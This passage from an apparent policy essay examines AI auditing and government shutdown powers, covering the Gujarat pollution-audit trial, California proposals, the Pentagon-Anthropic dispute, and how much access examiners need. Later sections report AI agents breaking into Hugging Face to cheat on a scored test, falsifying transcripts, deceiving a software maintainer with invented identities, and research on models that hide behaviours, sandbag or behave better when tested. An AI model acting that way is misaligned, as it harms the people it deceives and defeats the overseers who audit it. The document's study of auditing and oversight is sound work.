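To test the old system's honesty, the researchers also had the colleges recheck some of the plants that remained under it. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying with the law.

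The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones. However, auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the overall reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator usually kept its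 harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

The reduction looks smaller when the analysis limits the influence of a few extremely high readings, though the researchers found reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but cautioned that these figures depend on several strong assumptions.

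### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

The trial's clearest lesson for AI is that rules about auditors' qualifications and independence may achieve little while the audited company hires the auditor. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could serve one client, which AB 1405 does not appear to do, but auditors there still filed many false reports. AI evaluators may behave better, since many of them care about safety and have a public reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can work better where there are few auditors, but add that recent American history shows it is not enough without oversight.

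The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They explain why each might fail alone. If the plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work, even if somebody rechecked the readings. An assigned auditor might skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them. Higher pay without rechecks would give a dishonest auditor more money for the same false report. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign them at random.

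Rechecking is harder to transfer to AI than assignment or payment. A laboratory can measure particles again and compare the result with a legal limit. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of hacking tests on the same version of a model with the same tools, and a large difference in results would be informative. No such check exists for a judgement that a company's safety culture is sound, or that a model is hiding a capability that nobody has managed to draw out. Bonuses for agreeing with a second evaluator could also make the first reluctant to report an unusual danger.

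AI also has far fewer companies and competent examiners. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms available in each year of the trial, while an official looking for a team to test a model for biological risk might find three. Each would need time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to get to know its client, which would probably suit AI better than drawing a new examiner for every model. A developer may also object to giving an examiner it has never vetted access to its weights. It could be allowed to reject one candidate on security grounds, but not to keep rejecting examiners until it got a friendly one.

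The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that acted on evidence. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants. If no authority acts on an accurate report about an AI model, the developer has much less reason to change anything. Independent verifiers are therefore a poor substitute for the enforcement powers that supporters of a regulator want, but they could help a regulator use those powers more accurately.

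### Having the state assign auditors

In November 2026 the experts advising Newsom, including Hadfield, recommended going further than the September laws. Besides the emergency shutdown power, they proposed requiring that independent auditors test AI models. The state would license these auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters reports that the experts also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. Mandatory audits and licensing would bring California close to what Hadfield and Clark originally described, but assignment would depart from their market because developers could no longer choose among competing regulators.

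| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who checks the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but rarely in practice |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, by random draw | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, by rechecking a sample |
| Regulatory markets (proposal) | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer | Government, by measuring outcomes |
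| California's September 2026 laws | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | A state agency, through registration and investigations |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Possibly the state | The developer | The state, through licensing |
| US nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Largely the plants, through fees to the commission | The commission |

Assigning auditors to developers would remove the auditors' fear of losing a client, but it would make them depend on whoever assigns them. An administration could send the harshest auditor available to a developer it was in dispute with, or an easy one to a company it favoured. Choosing at random from the licensed auditors would guard against both, at least where the state had licensed enough of them.

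How auditors are paid would also matter. The experts want to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which implies that the companies would keep paying those fees. If they could still negotiate the amount, they could press even an assigned auditor to do less work. A fixed fee would prevent this, as it did in Gujarat. The surcharge would do little harm if audits were compulsory, but while they are voluntary it would give developers another reason to avoid them.

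## The case against a government shutdown power, and the limits proposed for it

Better auditors would give officials better evidence, but critics of shutdown powers worry about how officials would act on it. They claim that officials will order shutdowns by mistake, that they will use the power for purposes other than safety, and that companies will invest less in AI if a government can switch off their products. These claims are independent, so each needs its own evidence.

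### What the critics object to

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The American proposals support their claim, since each would give the decision to someone different, and an order might cover a few accounts or a whole system. Poll respondents who say they support "a kill switch" could mean any of these.

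Klaassen and Frazier also cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Supporters can read this as a mandate to act, but a critic can reply that frightened voters will punish an official who fails to stop a disaster and will hardly notice one who shuts down a harmless model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more broadly in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that officials are far more likely to misuse the power than to end an emergency with it. He also sees a danger to free speech, because people use AI to find and publish information. His precedent is the "internet kill switch" of 2010, a proposed emergency power over computer networks. Its supporters gave it up partly because others feared that it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

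Thierer also objects that once a law sets a minimum, every company will meet it and stop there, which would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety" in place of competition to be safest. The model by Laufer and colleagues gives this some support, but only for a weak minimum that doesn't cover the original developer. The objection also fits the AI Kill Switch Act poorly, because the Act would require companies to be able to stop a system but wouldn't set any standard for how safe the system must be.

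The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, objects to who would hold the switch. FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026) reports that the foundation's campaigns manager, Greg Farough, trusts neither the AI companies nor an independent verifier with that much power over other people's computing. The article interprets this to mean that only the user should be able to activate the switch. That would protect users from losing a tool they depend on, but it would be useless when the user is the attacker or when a developer's own agents have escaped from a test.

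More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat behind the June 2026 order overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Their letter is good evidence that officials can misjudge a jailbreak, but someone who accepts that can still support a shutdown law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who complains that the government already has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal standard for using it. Refusing to pass a statute would leave that problem in place.

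### How often officials would be wrong

A simple decision rule helps to separate mistakes from bad luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a flaw that may lead to a disaster costing society 50. Shutting the model down costs 2, mostly in lost service, and prevents all of the harm. Disabling one capability, such as running code, costs 0.2 and prevents 80 percent of the harm. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the expected costs are:

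- 50*p* for doing nothing;
- 0.2 + 10*p* for disabling the capability, since a fifth of the harm remains;
- 2 for a full shutdown.

Shutdown is better than doing nothing when 50*p* is more than 2, so when the probability *p* is above 4 percent. Disabling the capability is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.5 percent. Full shutdown is better than disabling the capability only when *p* is above 18 percent.

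So officials should choose the narrower measure when the probability is between 0.5 and 18 percent. At 5 percent, an official who considered only shutdown or inaction would shut the model down, for a loss of 2, while disabling one capability would have meant an average loss of 0.7.

Officials who follow the rule perfectly will still stop many harmless models. Of every 100 models with an 18 percent chance of causing a disaster, about 82 would cause none. An unnecessary shutdown is therefore weak evidence that officials made a mistake. It is fairer to judge them by whether their estimate was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, which outsiders can do only if officials wrote the estimate down.

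The thresholds also depend on how bad the harm would be and how well the narrower measure works, and officials will know neither precisely.

| Assumption | Disabling beats doing nothing above | Shutdown beats doing nothing above | Shutdown beats disabling above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 5 | 5% | 40% | Never |
| Harm of 50 | 0.5% | 4% | 18% |
| Harm of 500 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Harm of 50, but disabling prevents only 40% of it | 1% | 4% | 6% |

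If officials care only about the average harm, uncertainty matters only when it changes that average. A harm equally likely to be 5 or 95 averages 50, which leaves the thresholds where they were. But estimates of disasters tend to be uncertain by multiples, which raises the average. If 5, 50 and 500 are equally likely, the average is 185, and full shutdown becomes the best choice above about 5 percent instead of 18. Supporters of a shutdown power can fairly argue that not knowing how bad the harm could be is a reason to act sooner.

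Critics can answer that, under this argument, an official who wants a shutdown can always imagine a disaster large enough to justify it. Adding a 1 percent chance that the harm would be 50,000 raises the average from 50 to about 550, which lowers the threshold for shutdown to below 2 percent. Hardly anyone can measure a 1 percent chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, so the rule constrains officials only if they must give evidence for the worst case as well as for the probability.

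Officials may also weigh harms unevenly. Suppose an official would take the full blame for a disaster but feels only a quarter of the cost of any restriction, because customers bear the rest. That official will prefer a full shutdown above 4.5 percent, a quarter of the correct threshold. An official who depends on the industry for expertise, or whose own department uses the model, may set the threshold too high.

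Waiting for better evidence can reduce losses more than either measure alone. At a probability of 20 percent, the danger is just likely enough to justify an immediate shutdown, which causes a loss of 2. Officials could instead disable the capability, at a loss of 0.2, and spend a day testing whether the danger is real. If it is real and does a tenth of its harm in that day, they also suffer a loss of 1 from the harm and 2 from the shutdown that follows. Averaged over both cases, real danger and false alarm, the loss is 0.8. If all of the harm could happen on the first day, the test comes too late, the average loss is 2.2, and officials should shut the model down at once. Much of the disagreement about emergency powers is about which of these situations to expect.

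Supporters of a shutdown power can cite a case in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrongly chose a narrower measure. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA left the model in service and had airlines tell pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the model three days later, after many foreign regulators had done so. Under the decision rule, the FAA's mistake was to overestimate how much harm the instructions to pilots would prevent.

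### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented evidence on abuse comes from a dispute over military contracts. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

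Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two threats he made. One was to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as too dangerous to use and bar it from defence work. The other was to treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

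Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X. He added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the California case. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a prior hearing and broken the procurement law. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum dated three days after the public announcements. The official who wrote it warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the undisputed evidence was that the company has no access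 to a model once the department has deployed it. The official also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing the memorandum, the official wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email about the contract to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the second law, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motives. ABC News' *Federal appeals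 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

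The dispute supports the critics on one important point. If Judge Lin is right, senior officials used a national security power to punish a company for what it said, even though the law already contained several of the safeguards people now propose for AI shutdowns. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary had to consult officials, find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Hegseth asserted in his letter that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

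The Pentagon case is weaker evidence about a safety regulator. The Pentagon was a customer, and Judge Lin agreed that it could choose its suppliers. The designation did not stop the public from using Claude. The department also wanted fewer restrictions on the model, whereas a safety regulator would usually want more. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department's need to control tools that its missions depend on, but accepts that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". Most of that argument would not apply to a dispute about whether a public chatbot is safe.

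Even an agency with no contracts to negotiate might behave like the Pentagon under the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the shutdown power to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. The court record shows that within days of the president turning against Anthropic in February, the Treasury dropped Anthropic's products and leaders at Homeland Security gave instructions to block its tools. Judge Lin's findings are therefore a good argument for giving a shutdown power to someone the president cannot easily remove, but a weaker argument against having such a power at all.

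### Would companies invest less?

Thierer cites commercial drones as an example of lost investment. He argues that years of American approvals and paperwork let China dominate the drone market, and that strict rules could have the same effect on AI because American law does not bind Chinese developers. Five senators raised a related worry in August, writing that unpredictable restrictions on American models give customers a reason to switch to Chinese models with downloadable weights.

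The comparison with drones fits licensing better than emergency orders. An operator that needs permission to fly bears the cost every time, while a shutdown power that officials never use costs a developer little beyond what it spends on being able to stop. An 18-day suspension, like the one in June, would cost a developer about 5 percent of a model's annual revenue. If investors expected a one-in-twenty chance of that each year, the average loss would be about 0.25 percent, compared with 5 percent if the suspension lasted the whole year. Investors should therefore care much more about how long an order can last than about whether the power exists.

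Anthropic's experience is the nearest thing to a test. Within nine months, the government banned it from federal work, took its best models offline for 18 days and beat it in an appeals court. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors knew all this and still bought shares. Without the disputes they might have paid more, and a smaller company might not have survived the same treatment. Anthropic told the California court that the February measures would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone if they had stayed in force.

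CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves government contractors less certain of what counts as a supply-chain risk. Such uncertainty comes from vague powers, and a statute with clear limits might reduce it.

### Published triggers and written findings

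American bank regulators act on triggers that Congress set in advance. Under a 1991 law, they sort banks into five categories by capital, which is roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. Restrictions tighten as a bank falls through the categories. If its tangible equity drops to 2 percent of its assets, regulators must normally have it taken over within 90 days. Congress adopted the system after officials let failing savings banks stay open in the 1980s, at great cost to taxpayers. Preset triggers therefore restrain officials who are too lenient as well as those who are too harsh.

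Numerical triggers miss any danger they do not measure. Silicon Valley Bank was still in the best capital category shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, because the official ratio ignored large losses on bonds that the bank had not yet sold. A trigger for AI would have the same weakness and would be based on much less experience. A law might set the trigger at 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but the first real emergency might be a model that had copied itself to a hostile state's servers without hurting anyone.

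Critics want clear triggers because officials could abuse discretion, while supporters think some discretion is necessary because nobody can list every danger. A law could let officials act on a published trigger with ordinary evidence, but require stronger evidence, and a judge's approval within days, for action on an unlisted danger. Thresholds for the published triggers should also be hard for developers to manipulate. For example, if an incident counts only when it causes $100 million in damage, a company has a reason to estimate the damage at $95 million.

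Written findings take officials little time, but the Pentagon's case shows that a bare assertion can satisfy the requirement. A useful finding would give the evidence, the estimated probability and size of the harm, the narrower measures that officials rejected and the reason they could not wait. Officials could put secret evidence in an annex for a judge with the necessary clearance. They could release a page of reasons with the order and the full finding within 48 hours, which would address an objection supporters may raise, that nobody can write all this while an agent is attacking a power grid. The order would have to lapse if the full finding never came.

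### Narrow and temporary orders

A duty to choose the least restrictive measure follows from the decision rule, since the narrower measure is best over most of the range in which officials might want to shut a model down. The duty is hard to apply because the developer may be the only one who knows what each measure would prevent. If the narrower measure stopped 99 percent of the harm in the example, a full shutdown would never be justified. Anthropic's eventual filter blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use Amazon's technique, but it did not exist on the day of the order, and officials were also worried about techniques that nobody had yet found.

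The duty can apply before or after a shutdown. In a fast emergency, officials could stop the whole model first and then have two days to explain why disabling some functions would not be enough. The developer would have to propose an alternative and let examiners test it. A developer with good evidence could get its model running again quickly, while one that refused access would have to wait.

Expiry dates protect developers from an order that continues only because nobody reviews it. In American federal courts, a restraining order that a judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. Under a 14-day limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and officials would have had to justify the rest of the suspension.

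Supporters worry that a developer could stall until the order expired. Allowing renewal deals with this, but it can become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An expiry date limits officials only if they need new evidence, or a different person's approval, to extend the order.

### Review before or after the order

Under the test in Judge Lin's ruling, a company normally has a right to notice and a chance to reply before the government permanently takes something from it. The government can act first when there is real urgency, for example when a suspected terrorist group would move its money as soon as it learned of a freeze. Without such urgency, the government must disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer, at least in writing, even if it cites national security in general terms.

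An early hearing also improves the decision. The Pentagon's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology works, and the judge thought the company "could have readily dispelled" it. In June, Anthropic might have been able to run its comparison with weaker models before the order instead of after it if it had had a few hours with Amazon's report.

Aviation law lets an airline challenge an emergency order as soon as it is issued. The FAA can suspend an airline's operating certificate at once if it finds an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review that finding. The board must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the suspension is lifted until the appeal is over. The board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

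The AI Kill Switch Act has the same first two periods, but the Secretary who issued the order would answer the request. Having an independent board answer it instead would cause no delay, because the order would stay in force in the meantime.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also make an order effective immediately. A plant's owner may ask the commission's hearing officers to lift it by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". This standard is modest for officials to meet, which suits a hazard where delay could be disastrous. Under the same standard, the Commerce Department would have had to produce some evidence in June, even if the public never saw it.

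Ordinary courts are slower. Under the House bill, a developer would appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the court that heard the Pentagon case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March, that the judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case was pending, and that they ruled on 25 September, 200 days after the filing, on an expedited schedule. In refusing the suspension, they weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's choice of suppliers during a war. A developer could expect similar caution in a case about a dangerous model, and it might already have replaced the model by the time it won.

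Supporters of strong emergency powers fear that a judge without technical training would restore a dangerous model because the developer's experts sounded more convincing. A small permanent panel with technical staff and security clearances would reduce that risk. For less urgent cases, the law could require a judge's approval before the government issues an order. Police can get a search warrant by telephone, and the hours between the government's first call and its letter in June were probably enough to consult a judge.

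### Compensation and conditions for resuming

None of the main American proposals would compensate a developer or its customers for a shutdown that proved unnecessary. Compensation would make officials consider losses that otherwise fall on others. Neglecting those losses is the bias that lowered the threshold to 4.5 percent in the example. Compensation could also encourage developers to be candid. When American officials destroy a farmer's animals to stop a disease from spreading, the government generally pays the market value, partly so that farmers will report sick animals instead of hiding them.

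Compensating a leading developer for weeks of lost revenue could cost billions, far more than compensating a farmer for a sick herd, and fear of the bill might stop an official from acting when the danger was real. Compensation should not depend on proof that the order was wrong, since most well-judged shutdowns would turn out to be false alarms. A capped payment to customers, with nothing for a developer that had hidden a flaw or broken a safety rule, would largely avoid both problems. Boeing, which had caused the fault in the 737 MAX, compensated the airlines that could not fly the plane, and AI customers could ask for similar terms in their contracts.

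Conditions for resuming matter more to most developers, because they determine how long an order lasts. The FAA kept the 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months. Before lifting the order, it published a draft list of requirements for public comment, including new flight-control software and wiring changes. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner had to submit a plan to fix this, and neither reactor restarted until 1989. Both companies knew what they had to fix, but the shutdowns still lasted more than a year.

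An equivalent for AI would have to be a test that a model can pass. A demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass would amount to a permanent ban. Officials could instead require that the known technique fail in at least 99 of 100 attempts, and that an outside team with two weeks of access find nothing equally serious. Officials could still respond to a different danger, which supporters may worry these conditions would miss, by issuing a new order with a new finding and a new right of review. Lutnick's June settlement did not separate new orders from old ones in this way, since he set no criteria for reimposing the controls, as Spencer Fane points out.

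## How much access an outside examiner needs

Requiring an outside team to test a model before it returns to service achieves little if the team cannot see enough to find what is wrong. Developers and examiners disagree about how much access that takes. In 2021, when the European Union was drafting the AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as studying its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, called this claim unsubstantiated and made the best-known argument against it.

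### The argument against testing only from outside

Casper and colleagues point out that a model has so many possible inputs that an examiner can try only a tiny fraction and has to guess which ones matter. Standard tests can easily miss a jailbreak or a backdoor, and a developer that knows the tests in advance can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either, because a language model's explanation of a decision often doesn't match how it reached that decision.

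Black-box testing can prove that a model has a fault, but not that it has none. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Even after a thousand even-handed answers, the next one could be slanted. But if the examiner cannot tell from the model's internal computations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to either.

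Access to the weights also makes it easier to attack a model. An examiner who has them can calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of trying changes at random. Researchers made some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating prompts this way on a freely available model and then using them on the closed ones. An examiner who can retrain a model can also check whether a few new examples bring back abilities that the developer thought it had removed.

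Casper and colleagues also wanted examiners to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, training data, documents and internal test results. An examiner who knows what the company has already tested can focus on what it has not. They admitted that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect, and that attacks written by people were still among the most effective against language models. They concluded that deeper access allows more scrutiny, and that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditor had.

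### What later experiments found

Later work supports the case for access to training data more clearly than the case for access to weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. Several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed.

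In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring one country, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best result, 58 percent, came from a black-box tool in which a second AI system wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. White-box tools helped somewhat with the easier models, but often made the agent less successful with the harder ones.

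This weakens the claim that an examiner with more access will find more. But the agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good evidence from its tools. A skilled person might have done better with the same tools. The most successful method also needed the model to continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which a public chat service doesn't allow, so even an examiner who never looks inside a model may need special permission from its developer.

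Since 2024, there has also been more reason to doubt that models behave the same way in audits as in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as an advantage of black-box audits that their results faithfully show how a system would behave in practice. However, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites evidence that capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it. If so, a clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be, and examiners have more reason to check the model's internals for signs that it can tell a test from real use. Methods for doing this are still immature. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that hide their abilities, several techniques looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were hiding them.

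Deeper access can also help the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that it reduces false alarms, because examiners can repeat a surprising test and learn how the developer's safeguards work. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a model far more capable than its predecessors may justify white-box access.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the research organisation AVERI and colleagues, starts from how confident the public needs to be and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

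| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some documents; written statements from the company | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the internals, sample logs, records of computer use, interviews with staff | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
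| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, training data, internal messages about safety | Deception that defeats the monitoring equipment itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. If a regulator demanded either today, no auditor could provide it.

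How much access an examiner needs depends on the claim in dispute. Black-box queries would have been enough for the comparison with weaker models in June 2026. Checking that a company has not secretly trained a more dangerous model would require access close to AAL-3, because the examiner would have to account for all of the company's computing power.

An audit at any level can also go out of date. If a developer loosens a filter or gives a model a new tool after the examiners leave, a favourable report may no longer describe the system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

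### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July 2026 to find out why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the study period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

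The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set, chosen by whether an agent had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR checked a random sample of messages and concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant ones. It says it significantly expanded and revised its report after each return visit.

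METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but they took part anyway.

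The investigators learned all this without being able to query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and cut off its own researchers' access too. Good records can therefore be more useful than access to the model for explaining an incident, which suggests that a regulator should secure the records first.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading because there was far too much material for the investigators. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on it, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Agents had falsified small passages in around 7 percent of the transcripts. METR saw no larger falsifications but could not rule them out.

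OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, and removed some background on how the main model was trained. In return, METR could describe the terms of its access and say whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the report didn't disclose. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits it worried that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of its judgement calls.

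The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent it. According to The Decoder, METR said a full investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the records METR saw were in some respects as deep as those in an AAL-2 audit, but six days on site is less time than even an AAL-1 audit normally takes.

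### UK AISI's tests of July 2026

UK AISI had its own incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. To measure their full capabilities, the institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, with the developers' permission, and had given the agents open access to the internet.

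In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent deceiving a real person over a sustained period without being told to. The institute noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour and found no evidence of resulting harm.

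These findings all came from black-box testing, so removing safeguards can reveal a great deal without anyone looking inside the model. A developer could fairly object that the results don't describe its public product. The institute acknowledges that the conditions were unusual and that some of its instructions misled the agent into believing the challenge had no legitimate solution. It also can't tell when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. But developers run models under similar conditions themselves, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face, so the findings are relevant to what happens inside companies.

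The incident gives developers a new reason to negotiate over access, because an examiner can cause harm with a developer's model. The institute had no live monitoring designed for the test. It is now adding some, will require staff to justify internet access, and plans to have METR review the incident. A future agreement could require such precautions before the developer turns off any safeguards, and specify who must warn any victims and pay for any damage.

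### Terms that could make access acceptable

Theft of the weights is the danger that is easiest to address by technical means. Examiners can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, on the company's machines, using accounts that expire when the audit ends. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on comparable terms. Remote access is cheaper but harder to secure, because an examiner could use some intermediate calculations to reconstruct the weights without copying them. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting the developer challenge particular requests before a neutral party. They also argue that a developer's employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire, may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors are.

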